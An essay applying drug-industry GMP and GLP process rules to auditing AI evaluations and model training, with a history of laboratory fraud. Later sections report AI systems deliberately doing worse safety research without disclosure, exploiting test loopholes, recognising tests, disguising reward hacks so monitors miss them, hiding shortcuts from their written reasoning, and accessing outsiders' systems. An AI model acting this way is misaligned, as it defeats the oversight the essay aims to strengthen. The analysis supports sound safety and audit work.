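# Good Manufacturing Practice and Good Laboratory Practice as models for auditing AI development

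## How drug regulators came to inspect the process as well as the product

Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) and Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) are sets of rules for making medicines and testing their safety. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces both. GMP covers the people, premises, procedures and records that a manufacturer uses to make a drug. GLP covers how laboratories plan, run, record and report non-clinical safety studies. FDA's *Nonclinical Laboratories Inspected under Good Laboratory Practices* defines these studies as laboratory experiments on animals, plants, microorganisms or parts of them to determine whether a product is safe. In the US Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), GMP for medicines is at 21 CFR Parts 210 and 211, and GLP is at 21 CFR Part 58. A third set of rules, Good Clinical Practice, covers trials in people.

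FDA approves a drug when it judges that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. Compliance with GLP is a separate matter that affects whether FDA's reviewers can believe the safety data. A study can follow GLP fully and still find that a compound causes tumours. GMP is meant to ensure that the tablets sold match the product FDA approved.

### Tainted tablets and the adulteration rule

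GMP grew out of a contamination in 1941, when the Winthrop Chemical Company sold tablets of sulfathiazole, an early antibacterial drug, that contained the sedative phenobarbital. The tablets killed or injured nearly 300 people. The fault lay in the plant, not in sulfathiazole itself, and FDA responded with demands for much tighter manufacturing controls.

In 1962, Congress wrote the idea of inspecting the process as well as the product into law through the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which are better known for making companies prove that their drugs work. FDA proposed its first detailed manufacturing rules on 14 February 1963. The final rule behind today's Parts 210 and 211 dates from 29 September 1978, according to *Preambles to 21 CFR Parts 210 and 211*, a list kept by ISPE, an industry engineering society.

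Any comparison with AI rests on a legal step in the 1962 statute, which treats a drug as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make, process, pack or hold it do not conform to current good manufacturing practice (21 U.S.C. 351(a)(2)(B)). The law already treated drugs as adulterated if they were prepared in insanitary conditions that might have contaminated them, and the 1962 statute extended that reasoning to the whole method of manufacture. Federal law also forbids companies to ship adulterated drugs across state lines, so a breach of procedure is enough to make a batch illegal to sell, even if FDA finds no defect in the drug itself.

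One reason to inspect the process is that testing the finished product can miss defects. Many tests destroy the tablet, so a manufacturer tests a sample and sells the rest. If one corner of a mixing vessel received too much of an ingredient, the sample may miss the affected tablets. Evidence that the company mixed the batch properly also applies to the tablets nobody tested.

The word "current" in the statutory phrase "current good manufacturing practice" lets the standard rise with industry practice without a new act of Congress. FDA can also relax its detailed rules while keeping its general statutory authority over how companies make drugs. According to ISPE, it did so in July 2008, when it exempted most drugs in the first phase of human trials from the GMP regulations.

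### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

GLP arose from a different problem than GMP did. Some laboratories issued reports that looked sound but that their records did not support. The worst known case is Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a private testing company in Northbrook, Illinois, which the Northwestern University professor Joseph Calandra founded in 1953. The historians Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, report that IBT performed about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all tests done in private US laboratories.

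IBT's largest customer was the chemical company Monsanto. In 1969 Monsanto hired IBT to run two-year animal studies of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), insulating and plasticizing chemicals that researchers had begun to find in wildlife and human tissue around the world. One early study found evidence of thin eggshells and effects on hatching, which disappointed Monsanto. Monsanto had IBT repeat some of the work with samples the chemical company described as cleaned up, hoping to find a higher dose at which the animals showed no harm.

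The animals lived in conditions that would have ruined any study. In *Faking It* (1983), the journalist Schneider described a room that staff called the "Swamp", where a faulty automatic watering system sprayed the cages with cold mist, mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, later testified that wild rats got into the building and chewed the caged rats' feet, and that technicians could no longer tell escaped laboratory rats from wild ones. Dead animals rotted until pathologists had no tissue left to examine. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it.

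Smith testified that nobody had collected body weights for certain intervals, and that he had watched his superior, Paul Wright, make up numbers to fill the gaps. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and went back there in late 1972 as toxicology manager. Also in 1972, Otis Fancher, another IBT toxicologist, warned colleagues that much of the data was "either fudged or collected with carelessness of incompetence".

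Another episode involved a changed conclusion rather than invented data. In 1975 Calandra sent Monsanto a draft report on two-year rat studies of its PCB products. The draft described one of them, Aroclor 1254, as "slightly tumorigenic". George Levinskas, Monsanto's manager of environmental assessment and toxicology, asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and Calandra made the change. Rosner and Markowitz have both served as expert witnesses against Monsanto in PCB lawsuits, so their interpretation calls for some care, but for these episodes they rely on company correspondence and sworn testimony.

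FDA found the problem in 1976, when one of its investigators, Adrian Gross, thought the results of an IBT study of the painkiller naproxen looked unrealistic and inspected the laboratory. In the raw records he repeatedly found the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which marked animals whose bodies were badly decomposed. FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, began to question IBT's other work. In July 1977, IBT's managers met with Monsanto's, and a Monsanto vice president asked whether the problems in twelve long-term rodent studies amounted to fraud. IBT's new president answered that there had been "extrapolation" and "faulty interpretations", and that he guessed this was fraud.

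On 4 May 1981 a federal grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two other IBT managers, Moreno Keplinger and James Plank. The indictment centred on trichlorocarbanilide, an antibacterial that FDA had approved for soaps and lotions on the basis of IBT reports. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had presented a study as lasting 24 months when many of the animals had been in it for much less time, and that the mortality tables hid a large share of the deaths. The judge declared a mistrial for Calandra, who needed heart surgery. The other three were found guilty on 21 October 1983, according to EPA (1983), which announced the verdict eleven days later. Rosner and Markowitz date the verdict to August, but October is more likely because the trial opened in April and Judge Cudahy put its length at six months in the 1985 appeal ruling.

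It is hard to say how much of IBT's output was fraudulent. EPA had registered pesticides on the basis of IBT data, and its staff reviewed the studies, first checking whether the raw data supported each final report. But according to EPA's account of the review, in April 1982 the agency stopped examining studies that a pesticide company had chosen not to audit. It presumed that the company had to replace those studies and treated them as invalid too. A count of "invalid" IBT studies therefore includes studies proven to be fabricated, sloppy studies, and studies that nobody rechecked.

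### From inspections to Good Laboratory Practice

FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025), the manual for its inspectors, traces the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules to inspections of laboratories in the 1970s and names no single offender. Several histories give a narrower account and come close to saying that misconduct at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) produced the rules.

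The other notorious case was G.D. Searle & Company, a drug manufacturer. Searle had a direct stake in the product under test, whereas IBT sold its services to others. *35 Years of GLP in Germany* describes both as cases of systematic misconduct, which became public in Senate hearings under Edward Kennedy. But much of what inspectors found across the laboratories FDA visited was incompetence: poor planning, untrained staff, bad equipment and missing documentation. *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development* also lists worse practices. Laboratories had borrowed blood data from other studies to serve as a control group, left out what they saw when they dissected the animals, and altered raw data to match the final report.

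That mixture of fraud and carelessness shaped the rules. Prosecutors already had a law against fraud, and they used it against IBT. But FDA had no way to tell a careful study from a careless one when both arrived as tidy reports, and it could not repeat thousands of two-year animal experiments itself. It could, however, require laboratories to keep records that an inspector could follow.

FDA published its proposal on 19 November 1976, a few months after Gross's visits to IBT and before the Senate heard the IBT evidence in March 1977. It allowed 120 days for comments and held public hearings. About half of the comments came from manufacturers and private laboratories. FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy (no relation to the senator), answered comments in the preamble to the final rule, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, has reproduced parts of his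 answers. Some commenters denied that FDA had the legal authority to make such rules. Others said that the cost would drive small laboratories out of business. More than 100 objected to the quality assurance unit, staff who check a study but do not direct or conduct it, and some of these argued that the unit would interfere with the judgement of the scientists in charge.

Kennedy conceded that testing would cost more but kept the unit. He also refused to exempt whole classes of products, such as medical devices, arguing that safety decisions about all of them should rest on data of the same integrity. The final rule appeared on 22 December 1978 and took effect on 20 June 1979. EPA issued matching standards for pesticide and chemical testing on 1 November 1983, citing the allegations against IBT as its reason.

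Breaching GMP makes a drug adulterated, while breaching GLP may lead FDA to reject a safety study, because the agency relies on a laboratory's documented compliance when deciding whether to accept one.

Rosner and Markowitz doubt that rules of this kind solve the problem, because the companies that pay for the science still have an interest in its result. The Aroclor edit partly supports their view, since record-keeping rules cannot stop a client from asking for milder wording. Good records do, however, let an outsider count the tumours and see that the wording is wrong.

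### The same question about AI

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. The safety evidence they offer the public is mostly safety evaluations, which test what a model can or tends to do in order to judge its risks. A process audit examines how the developer trained, tested and approved the model, including the training run, the computation that produces a model or a new version of one from data. The parallel with drugs is a fairly direct inference from the two regimes. An evaluation report reaches its reader as a finished document, much as an IBT report reached FDA. Checking whether the developer ran the test ten times and published the best result requires examining the process.

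People who look to drug regulation for help with AI have mostly borrowed the requirement for approval before sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gave the fullest early treatment in *Safe before sale* (2023), based on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. The report's main model is FDA's oversight of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category. It proposes requiring regulatory approval before a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products) goes on the market, with the burden of proof on the developer. The proposal also covers parts of the development process. Developers would have to notify regulators of large training runs in advance and document their models and datasets, and third parties would audit them before approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that FDA assesses products with narrow uses, that compliance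 costs could favour large companies, and that a regulator short of expertise may come to depend on the industry it oversees.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more sceptical in a 2024 memo on a meeting of experts, who did not always agree. It called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It argued that the FDA's methods apply best to a particular application, where someone can check whether the product works and is safe for its purpose. Nobody can list all the possible harms of the underlying base model in advance, so there is no obvious trial to run.

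That is a strong objection to copying drug approval but a much weaker one to copying GMP or GLP, because an auditor can establish whether a developer kept its test records, or changed its training data halfway through, without knowing every harm the model might cause. AI Now comes close to this position. It wanted, at a minimum, clear documentation of base models and their training data, and thought FDA-style record-keeping would make companies examine their own work and give enforcers records they could use later.

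*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), by Maximilian Schons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, names GMP and GLP and compares the stages of drug development with those of AI development. It matches the training runs that generate a model's first weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with the production of the first drug substance, and dangerous-capability tests with toxicology. The drug column lists independent auditors, safety committees and certified training, while the AI column mostly reads "Not a standard".

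Schons puts quality and safety at 50–90% of drug research and development costs, against low single digits for AI developers, but the drug figure includes clinical trials and abandoned candidates. In the worked example of a $1 billion drug, GMP quality requirements and manufacturing together cost about $66 million. Schons assigns two thirds of that to the GMP requirements, which is roughly 4% of the drug's total cost. On these rough numbers, controlled production is one of the cheaper practices AI developers could borrow.

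Better testing would cost far more. Schons wants developers to make statistical claims about misuse, and uses the rule of three to calculate how large the experiments must be. If each team of attackers has a probability *p* of getting a dangerous capability out of a model, then *n* independent teams all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives *p* of about 3/*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one team in 1,000 would succeed, a developer needs about 3,000 failed attempts. If each attempt by well-funded attackers costs $1 million, the total is $3 billion, around a hundred times the cost of a large late-stage drug trial. Schons proposes narrowing what a model can do so that it needs fewer of these experiments. Drug manufacturers have a milder version of this problem with the tablets they don't test, and they use GMP to manage it.

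Others have since looked to drug regulators for lessons on testing. Among them, Benamouzig and Carpenter stress in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that a medicine's benefits and harms are both unknown at first. Schons also points out that drug rules in general were designed to protect patients from a harmful product, not to stop someone from using it to harm others. Many of the worst fears about AI involve such deliberate misuse. A process audit could confirm that a developer ran its misuse tests as planned, but neither GMP nor GLP was written to determine whether those were the right tests.

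## Rules for trustworthy test data, applied to AI safety evaluations

### One animal study, from protocol to archive

Suppose a drug company hires a laboratory to feed a new compound to rats for two years and count the tumours. Under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the laboratory's managers must first appoint a study director, the one scientist responsible for how staff run the study and what the report concludes. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), the text of 21 CFR Part 58, calls this person "the single point of study control".

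The study director signs and dates a written protocol, which the sponsor (the company paying for the study) also approves. The protocol gives the purpose of the study, the strain and number of animals, each dose, what staff will measure and how often, how they will guard against bias, and the proposed statistical methods. The director can change it later but must record the change and the reason, and sign again. An inspector can then compare the planned length of the study with the dates in each animal's records. This check would have made it harder to pass off a shorter study as a 24-month one, which prosecutors alleged happened in the Industrial Bio-Test (IBT) case.

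The file must also establish the identity, strength and purity of each batch of the compound, which Part 58 calls the test article. If the study runs for more than four weeks, the laboratory keeps a reserve sample of each batch. IBT repeated PCB work with Monsanto's "cleaned up" samples, and batch records would have shown that the two rounds tested different material.

Raw data are the original worksheets, notes and instrument records that someone would need to reconstruct the report. Staff write them in ink, date and initial each entry, and correct mistakes so that the original entry stays readable. Cage labels identify each animal, and written procedures cover animals found dead. The study director must authorise any deviation from a procedure, and staff must document it in the raw data. These rules address the crudest misconduct at IBT, the invented body weights and swapped animals. A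 determined liar can still write false numbers in ink, but has to fake the date and initials on every entry, and other people's records of the same animals may contradict the false ones.

Staff of the independent quality assurance unit inspect the study while it is running. At IBT, such an inspection would have taken someone into the "Swamp". The staff report serious problems immediately to the study director and to management, but FDA inspectors cannot routinely see those findings. At the end of the study, the staff compare the final report with the raw data and sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections.

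The unit also keeps the master schedule, a list of every non-clinical study at the laboratory. The list is indexed by test article and gives each study's start date, current status, sponsor and study director. If a laboratory drops a study after a bad result, or repeats it in the hope of a better one, the original study stays on the list.

The study director signs the final report, which must describe anything that may have affected the quality of the data and include the signed report of each scientist involved. Later corrections must be made in a signed amendment that gives reasons. These rules would only partly have guarded against the milder wording about tumours in the Aroclor study, because Monsanto asked for that change at the draft stage, before any amendment rule would apply. But the final report would still have included a pathologist's signed report alongside the softened conclusion.

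Everything then goes into an archive managed by a named person. The retention periods are fairly short. For example, a laboratory may discard a study's records two years after it ends if nobody submitted the study to FDA. If the laboratory closes, the sponsor takes over the archive. IBT's raw records revealed its misconduct, so a laboratory that can lose its records can easily avoid being caught.

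### The same steps for a test of biological-weapons knowledge

Suppose a frontier developer wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It plans to ask the model 200 questions about fixing failed virology experiments and compare its score with that of human experts. AI evaluators' published guidance does not follow Part 58, so the match drawn here between the regulation's steps and the developer's is an inference from the regulation. A developer that tests its own model is both sponsor and testing facility, which Part 58 allows.

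Before anyone runs the test, the protocol would fix the questions, the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the grading method and the treatment of refusals. It would also state which score changes the decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill.

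The protocol should also specify the computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites cyberattack tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. A developer that picks the budget after seeing some results can therefore change the score substantially.

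The test article is the exact model version. A digital fingerprint of the weights would identify it, along with a record of the system prompt, the safeguards in force and the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and memory). If the developer tests an early snapshot and releases a later one, the result applies to a different batch. Even a fixed version can change in use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document from July 2026, warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state because of compression or software faults. GLP laboratories face a similar problem when compounds break down in the feed, so they test the mixture periodically. The counterpart of the GLP reserve sample is a stored copy of the weights.

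Raw data would be the full transcripts, including every prompt, answer, tool call and grade, any reasoning the model wrote, the settings and the version of the test code. A case in OpenAI's guidance shows why the score alone is not enough. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

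A deviation might be switching automated graders halfway through, raising the budget after a weak first run, or removing eleven questions the model refused to answer. Each could be sensible. The head of the evaluation would approve the change and record the reason, and the change would be disclosed in the final report. An employee from outside the evaluation team would watch some of the runs, recompute the score from the transcripts, and sign a dated statement.

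A master schedule would be more useful for AI evaluations than in toxicology, because an AI evaluation is much cheaper to repeat than a two-year rat study. Suppose a model is dangerous, but chance variation gives it a 20% probability of scoring below the 60% line on any one run. If the runs are independent, a team that runs the test ten times and publishes the lowest score has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, probability of reporting a reassuring result. The published report would look just like one from a team that ran the test once. A master schedule would show ten entries for the same model version, and an auditor could ask for the other nine reports. McCaslin and colleagues have found no such case in safety testing, but they note that companies have tried several model variants against general capability benchmarks, and they think the problem could spread.

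A developer could get around this by calling every alarming run exploratory once it has seen the score. Part 58 exempts basic exploratory studies, and AI evaluators have good reasons to make many trial runs, since they need to fix bugs and find prompts that bring out what a model can do. Each run would therefore need an entry, made before it starts, stating its purpose. Each laboratory's list under Part 58 also covers only its own studies, so a developer that uses four outside evaluators would need to keep a single list covering all of them.

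### What AI evaluators already ask for

McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard is a 28-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, written with advice from 23 experts. It covers the exact model version, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the grading, the uncertainty of the score and the comparison with humans. It also includes whether testers set their thresholds in advance and whether anyone disagreed about the results.

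In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 8 were met in full by at least one report, another 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any report. No report gave an example question, full details of how the testers elicited answers, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

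Those totals overstate how well each report did, because they combine the best of all three. On any single test, the Claude report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report did so for 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and some of their judgements were subjective, but they sent their scores to the companies and considered objections. They also picked companies that were already among the most open. Reporting may have improved since.

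The 2026 documents go further in places. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state which claim a test supports, describe the harness and budget, and explain how they checked for cheating, refusals and leaked answers. The International Network, whose ten governmental members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, comes closest to GLP on record-keeping. It tells evaluators to write the protocol first, keep full logs, and document each change and the reason for it. It also suggests that testers adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the questions and save the rest for the final score.

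| Part of GLP | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | OpenAI | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol before the test | Partly: asks whether thresholds came first | No | Yes, but no signature |
| Exact test article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raw data | No duty to keep them | Partly: asks for supporting evidence | Yes, full logs |
| Deviations | Partly: changes to a benchmark's usual method | Partly: changes of harness | Yes, each change and its reason |
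| One responsible head | No | No | No |
| Master schedule | No, only the number of runs for a reported test | No, only attempts and retries | No, but each log carries its purpose |
| Independent quality unit | No, but outsiders can vouch for withheld details | No | No |
| Archive with a retention period | No | No | Keeps logs, sets no period |

The gaps are mostly in organisation. Evaluators have worked out fairly well what to write down, but nobody has to sign for the whole test, check it from outside the team or list the tests that went unreported. The Network's document defines preregistration, which includes approving the experiments before testers get access to the model, and calls it best practice, but the definition appears only in the glossary. The document is aimed at outside evaluators running automated capability tests, and leaves out red-teaming and tests of how a model tends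 to behave.

### Good records of a disputed test

GLP does much less to ensure that an experiment could have found the harm in the first place. That question is central to a long dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastic bottles and can linings that acts like the hormone estrogen. FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had judged it safe at the levels people consume, relying mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies. They gave much less weight to hundreds of government-funded academic studies, many of which reported harm at low doses.

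In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008), Myers, vom Saal and colleagues objected that GLP "specifies nothing about the quality of the research design". Their best evidence concerned positive controls, animals that receive a substance known to cause the effect being tested for. If those animals don't respond, the experiment could not have detected the effect. In two GLP studies, animals given a powerful synthetic estrogen showed no response, and a US expert panel rejected both studies as unusable. A newer mouse study, directed by Rochelle Tyl at the research institute RTI International, did get a response to the natural hormone estradiol, but only at a dose that Myers and colleagues considered far too high for a test of low-dose effects. They also found that the control animals' prostates weighed over 70% more than those in other studies, and suspected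 that staff had weighed surrounding tissue as well.

In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, Tyl (2009) replied that the mice had eaten the estradiol in their feed, much as people take in BPA, and that this route needs a higher dose. Critics had compared her study with ones that used other estrogens, injections, implants or cell cultures. She had also seen an effect on the uterus at a tenth of the control dose. Prostates grow with age, and those of her mice were within the published size range. Tyl also criticized an influential academic study that had six or seven males per group and whose result larger studies could not reproduce. Her own study had 28 mice of each sex per group in each generation.

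Tyl's reply also distinguishes GLP, which governs the records, from official test guidelines, which determine what to measure. A new measurement enters a guideline only after laboratories have validated it. Her critics blame that process for regulators' reliance on outdated tests. Congress ordered new screening for hormone-disrupting chemicals in 1996, but according to *Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2009), EPA announced a set of procedures only in 2009.

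According to the same letter, the published article on the mouse study put the animals' age at about 14 weeks, but Tyl told one hearing that they were six months old and another that they were five months old. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) add that the chemical industry had paid for all of her BPA research. An auditor should be able to establish the age of the mice from a GLP archive, but not whether estradiol in feed was a sensitive enough control.

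EFSA (2023) later cut the tolerable daily intake of BPA 20,000-fold, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. This time it followed a protocol set in advance and counted studies whether or not they followed official guidelines, as *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023) describes. EFSA no longer sets academic studies aside for not following GLP. The new limit is based on a rise in certain immune cells in mice. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) disputes that this change is harmful or relevant to people, and the European Medicines Agency disagrees with EFSA on similar grounds.

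AI tests, like laboratory assays, can be too insensitive to detect real differences. The o3 report included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's developer, SecureBio, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires them to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been near its ceiling. OpenAI broke no protocol, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. Perfect GLP records would have accurately preserved both 59% scores without revealing the improvement. A positive control, such as a model already known to have the dangerous skill, could help check that the test detects it.

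### Alleged fraud at a certified laboratory

GLP can also fail at its original purpose. In October 2019 German television broadcast allegations by an animal-welfare activist who had worked undercover at the Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT), a GLP-certified contract laboratory in Hamburg. *Dangerous Confidence in "Good Laboratory Practice"* (2020), published by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that former employees then described similar breaches going back to 2005. *Fraud in German laboratory casts additional doubts on the 2017 re-approval*, published by the campaign group PAN Europe, lists allegations that staff replaced dead animals with live ones and changed tumours to "inflammations" in the data. IBT's staff had also replaced dead animals with live ones four decades earlier.

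Officials were more cautious. BfR's *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020) reported that the authorities had withdrawn one site's licence over suspected animal-welfare breaches and that state inspectors handled GLP allegations. It said that falsifying a GLP study takes "high effort and criminal energy". The file on the weedkiller glyphosate included LPT studies, and its European assessors still called the fraud "only a suspicion" in Ctgb's *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020). All three LPT sites had closed by mid-2022, according to the campaign group Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, which credits public pressure.

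If the former employees are right, the breaches went on for about fourteen years despite regular inspections, until an infiltrator exposed them. An AI developer's staff could hide breaches more easily in one way, because they can edit or delete a transcript without leaving the marks that a change to a paper record would. Logs that nobody on the evaluation team can alter would remove much of that advantage.

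### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a rat in a toxicology study, a language model may recognise from the wording of a task that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by giving the model reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its abilities. OpenAI reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

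The model still answered correctly almost every time, with scores of 99.6% to 100%. Apollo therefore measured recognition of the test but found little evidence that the model deliberately underperformed. Good behaviour on a test of honesty is hard to interpret when the model has apparently noticed the test. Apollo could see that awareness because OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning, so that reasoning belongs in the raw data. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Part 58 requires a protocol to include methods for controlling bias, which in animal studies often means hiding from staff which animals got the drug. An AI protocol would also have to hide from the model that it is being tested, or at least compare versions with and without the cues that reveal the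 test.

Models can also help run the tests, but they may not do it reliably. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing that it had done so. Part 58 has separate rules for staff, who need suitable training, and instruments, which need regular calibration. A model that writes test code or grades answers has features of both. STREAM already covers whether developers compared an automated grader with human experts, and a GLP-style protocol could require that comparison for each new version of the grader.

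## Rules for controlled production, applied to model training

### How little a sample can prove

Suppose 1% of the tablets in a batch are contaminated and the manufacturer tests 20 of them. Each tablet has a 99% chance of being clean, so the batch passes with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of catching the problem, the manufacturer would have to test 299 tablets. GMP requires a test of each batch before release but doesn't rely on that test alone.

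The rule of three, which Schons used to estimate the cost of misuse experiments, comes from the same formula. For a failure rate *p* and *n* trials, taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. A rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore requires 3,000 clean trials. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a model that handles a million requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day.

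The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester recognises a failure. Evaluation prompts may break all three assumptions. A developer might write 30 scenarios and generate 100 variants of each. If the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together, the 3,000 results count as 30 independent trials, and the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10%. People trying to get a dangerous answer also keep rewording their prompts until one works, rather than choosing the wording at random.

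Tablets in a batch differ from one another, so manufacturers test a sample and rely on good mixing records as evidence about the rest. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so testers sample the situations the model could face. Good training records are evidence about the untested situations only to the extent that someone understands how training shapes behaviour.

### From master record to release

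FDA wrote 21 CFR Part 211 for medicines, so the training records matched to its controls here are an inference from the regulation.

Production starts from a master record, the approved recipe, which lists the ingredients and their weights, the instructions and the expected yield. One person prepares and signs it, and a second checks and signs it independently. For every batch, operators fill in a batch record with the ingredient lots, the equipment, the actual yield and the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step. An AI developer's master record would be a signed training plan listing the data sources, code version, training stages and reward settings (the rules for scoring the model's attempts). The batch record would log what actually ran, including restarts, the reward code in use and each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights). Engineers need much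 of this information anyway to resume a run that crashes.

Process validation is evidence that a manufacturing process works consistently. Drug manufacturers traditionally made three full-size batches in a row. A frontier AI developer can hardly repeat its largest training run three times, but it can validate the parts of the process. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes checks on training environments, which consist of practice tasks and the code that scores them. Before training, staff looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly. They fixed many problems but missed some, and they have not measured how well the checks work.

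Anthropic measured its monitoring of the training itself by feeding the monitors known reward hacks. They caught about 90% of the hacks often enough for each to count as a severe problem. One hack they didn't catch reliably was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts to disguise hacks that the monitors had previously caught, about 40% of those hacks dropped below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against these monitors.

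Under change control, the quality control unit must approve a new procedure before operators use it. Model training can also change midway. After Anthropic began piloting Mythos Preview internally, it added training environments that penalised the model for gaining unauthorised access and for destructive workarounds. It deliberately made these environments unlike its evaluations, so that a better score would not just reflect practice on the test. Change control would require staff to record that reasoning beforehand, along with the side effects they expected and the approver's name.

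Part 211 also requires a manufacturer to investigate unexplained discrepancies, even after the batch has shipped, and to extend the investigation to other batches that may share the fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a comparable investigation. An error had connected supposedly offline security tests to the internet, and Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. While assembling files for METR, an outside organization, it found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no other incidents as serious.

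Finally, the quality control unit reviews the whole batch record and releases or rejects the batch, which stays in quarantine until then. The equivalent in model training would be a signed decision by people outside the training team who have the power to reject the model. They would have to make this decision before internal use as well as before public release. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed the model internally.

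In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring triggers an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, and Anthropic did so for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that ad hoc slowdowns were not enough and that pacing should be predictable and verifiable. GMP release has some of that predictability, because the manufacturer sets the acceptance limits before making the batch.

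### A deviation record for a training error

In October 2026 Google disclosed an error in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The training code had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Set out as a GMP deviation record, the case might look like this:

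| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Approved procedure | The reward does not depend on the model's written reasoning |
| Deviation | A penalty for shortcuts reached that reasoning |
| Product affected | One small training run, not part of any production model |
| Change in what the model wrote | Wording associated with shortcuts fell by 61% |
| Change in what the model did | Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26% |
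| Unmentioned shortcuts | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |
| Comparison | In a similar run in which the reward could not see the reasoning, such wording stayed roughly level |
| Decision | For the quality control unit: whether anyone may use these weights, or text the model wrote, in later training |

Searching the finished model's reasoning for admissions of cheating would have shown a large improvement, while examining its solutions would have revealed more shortcuts but not why the model had stopped mentioning them. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. The training record shows the likely cause, which the comparison run supports, and gives testers reason not to treat the model's silence as good behaviour. An auditor would also want to know how the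 error got into the code and which other runs had used that code.

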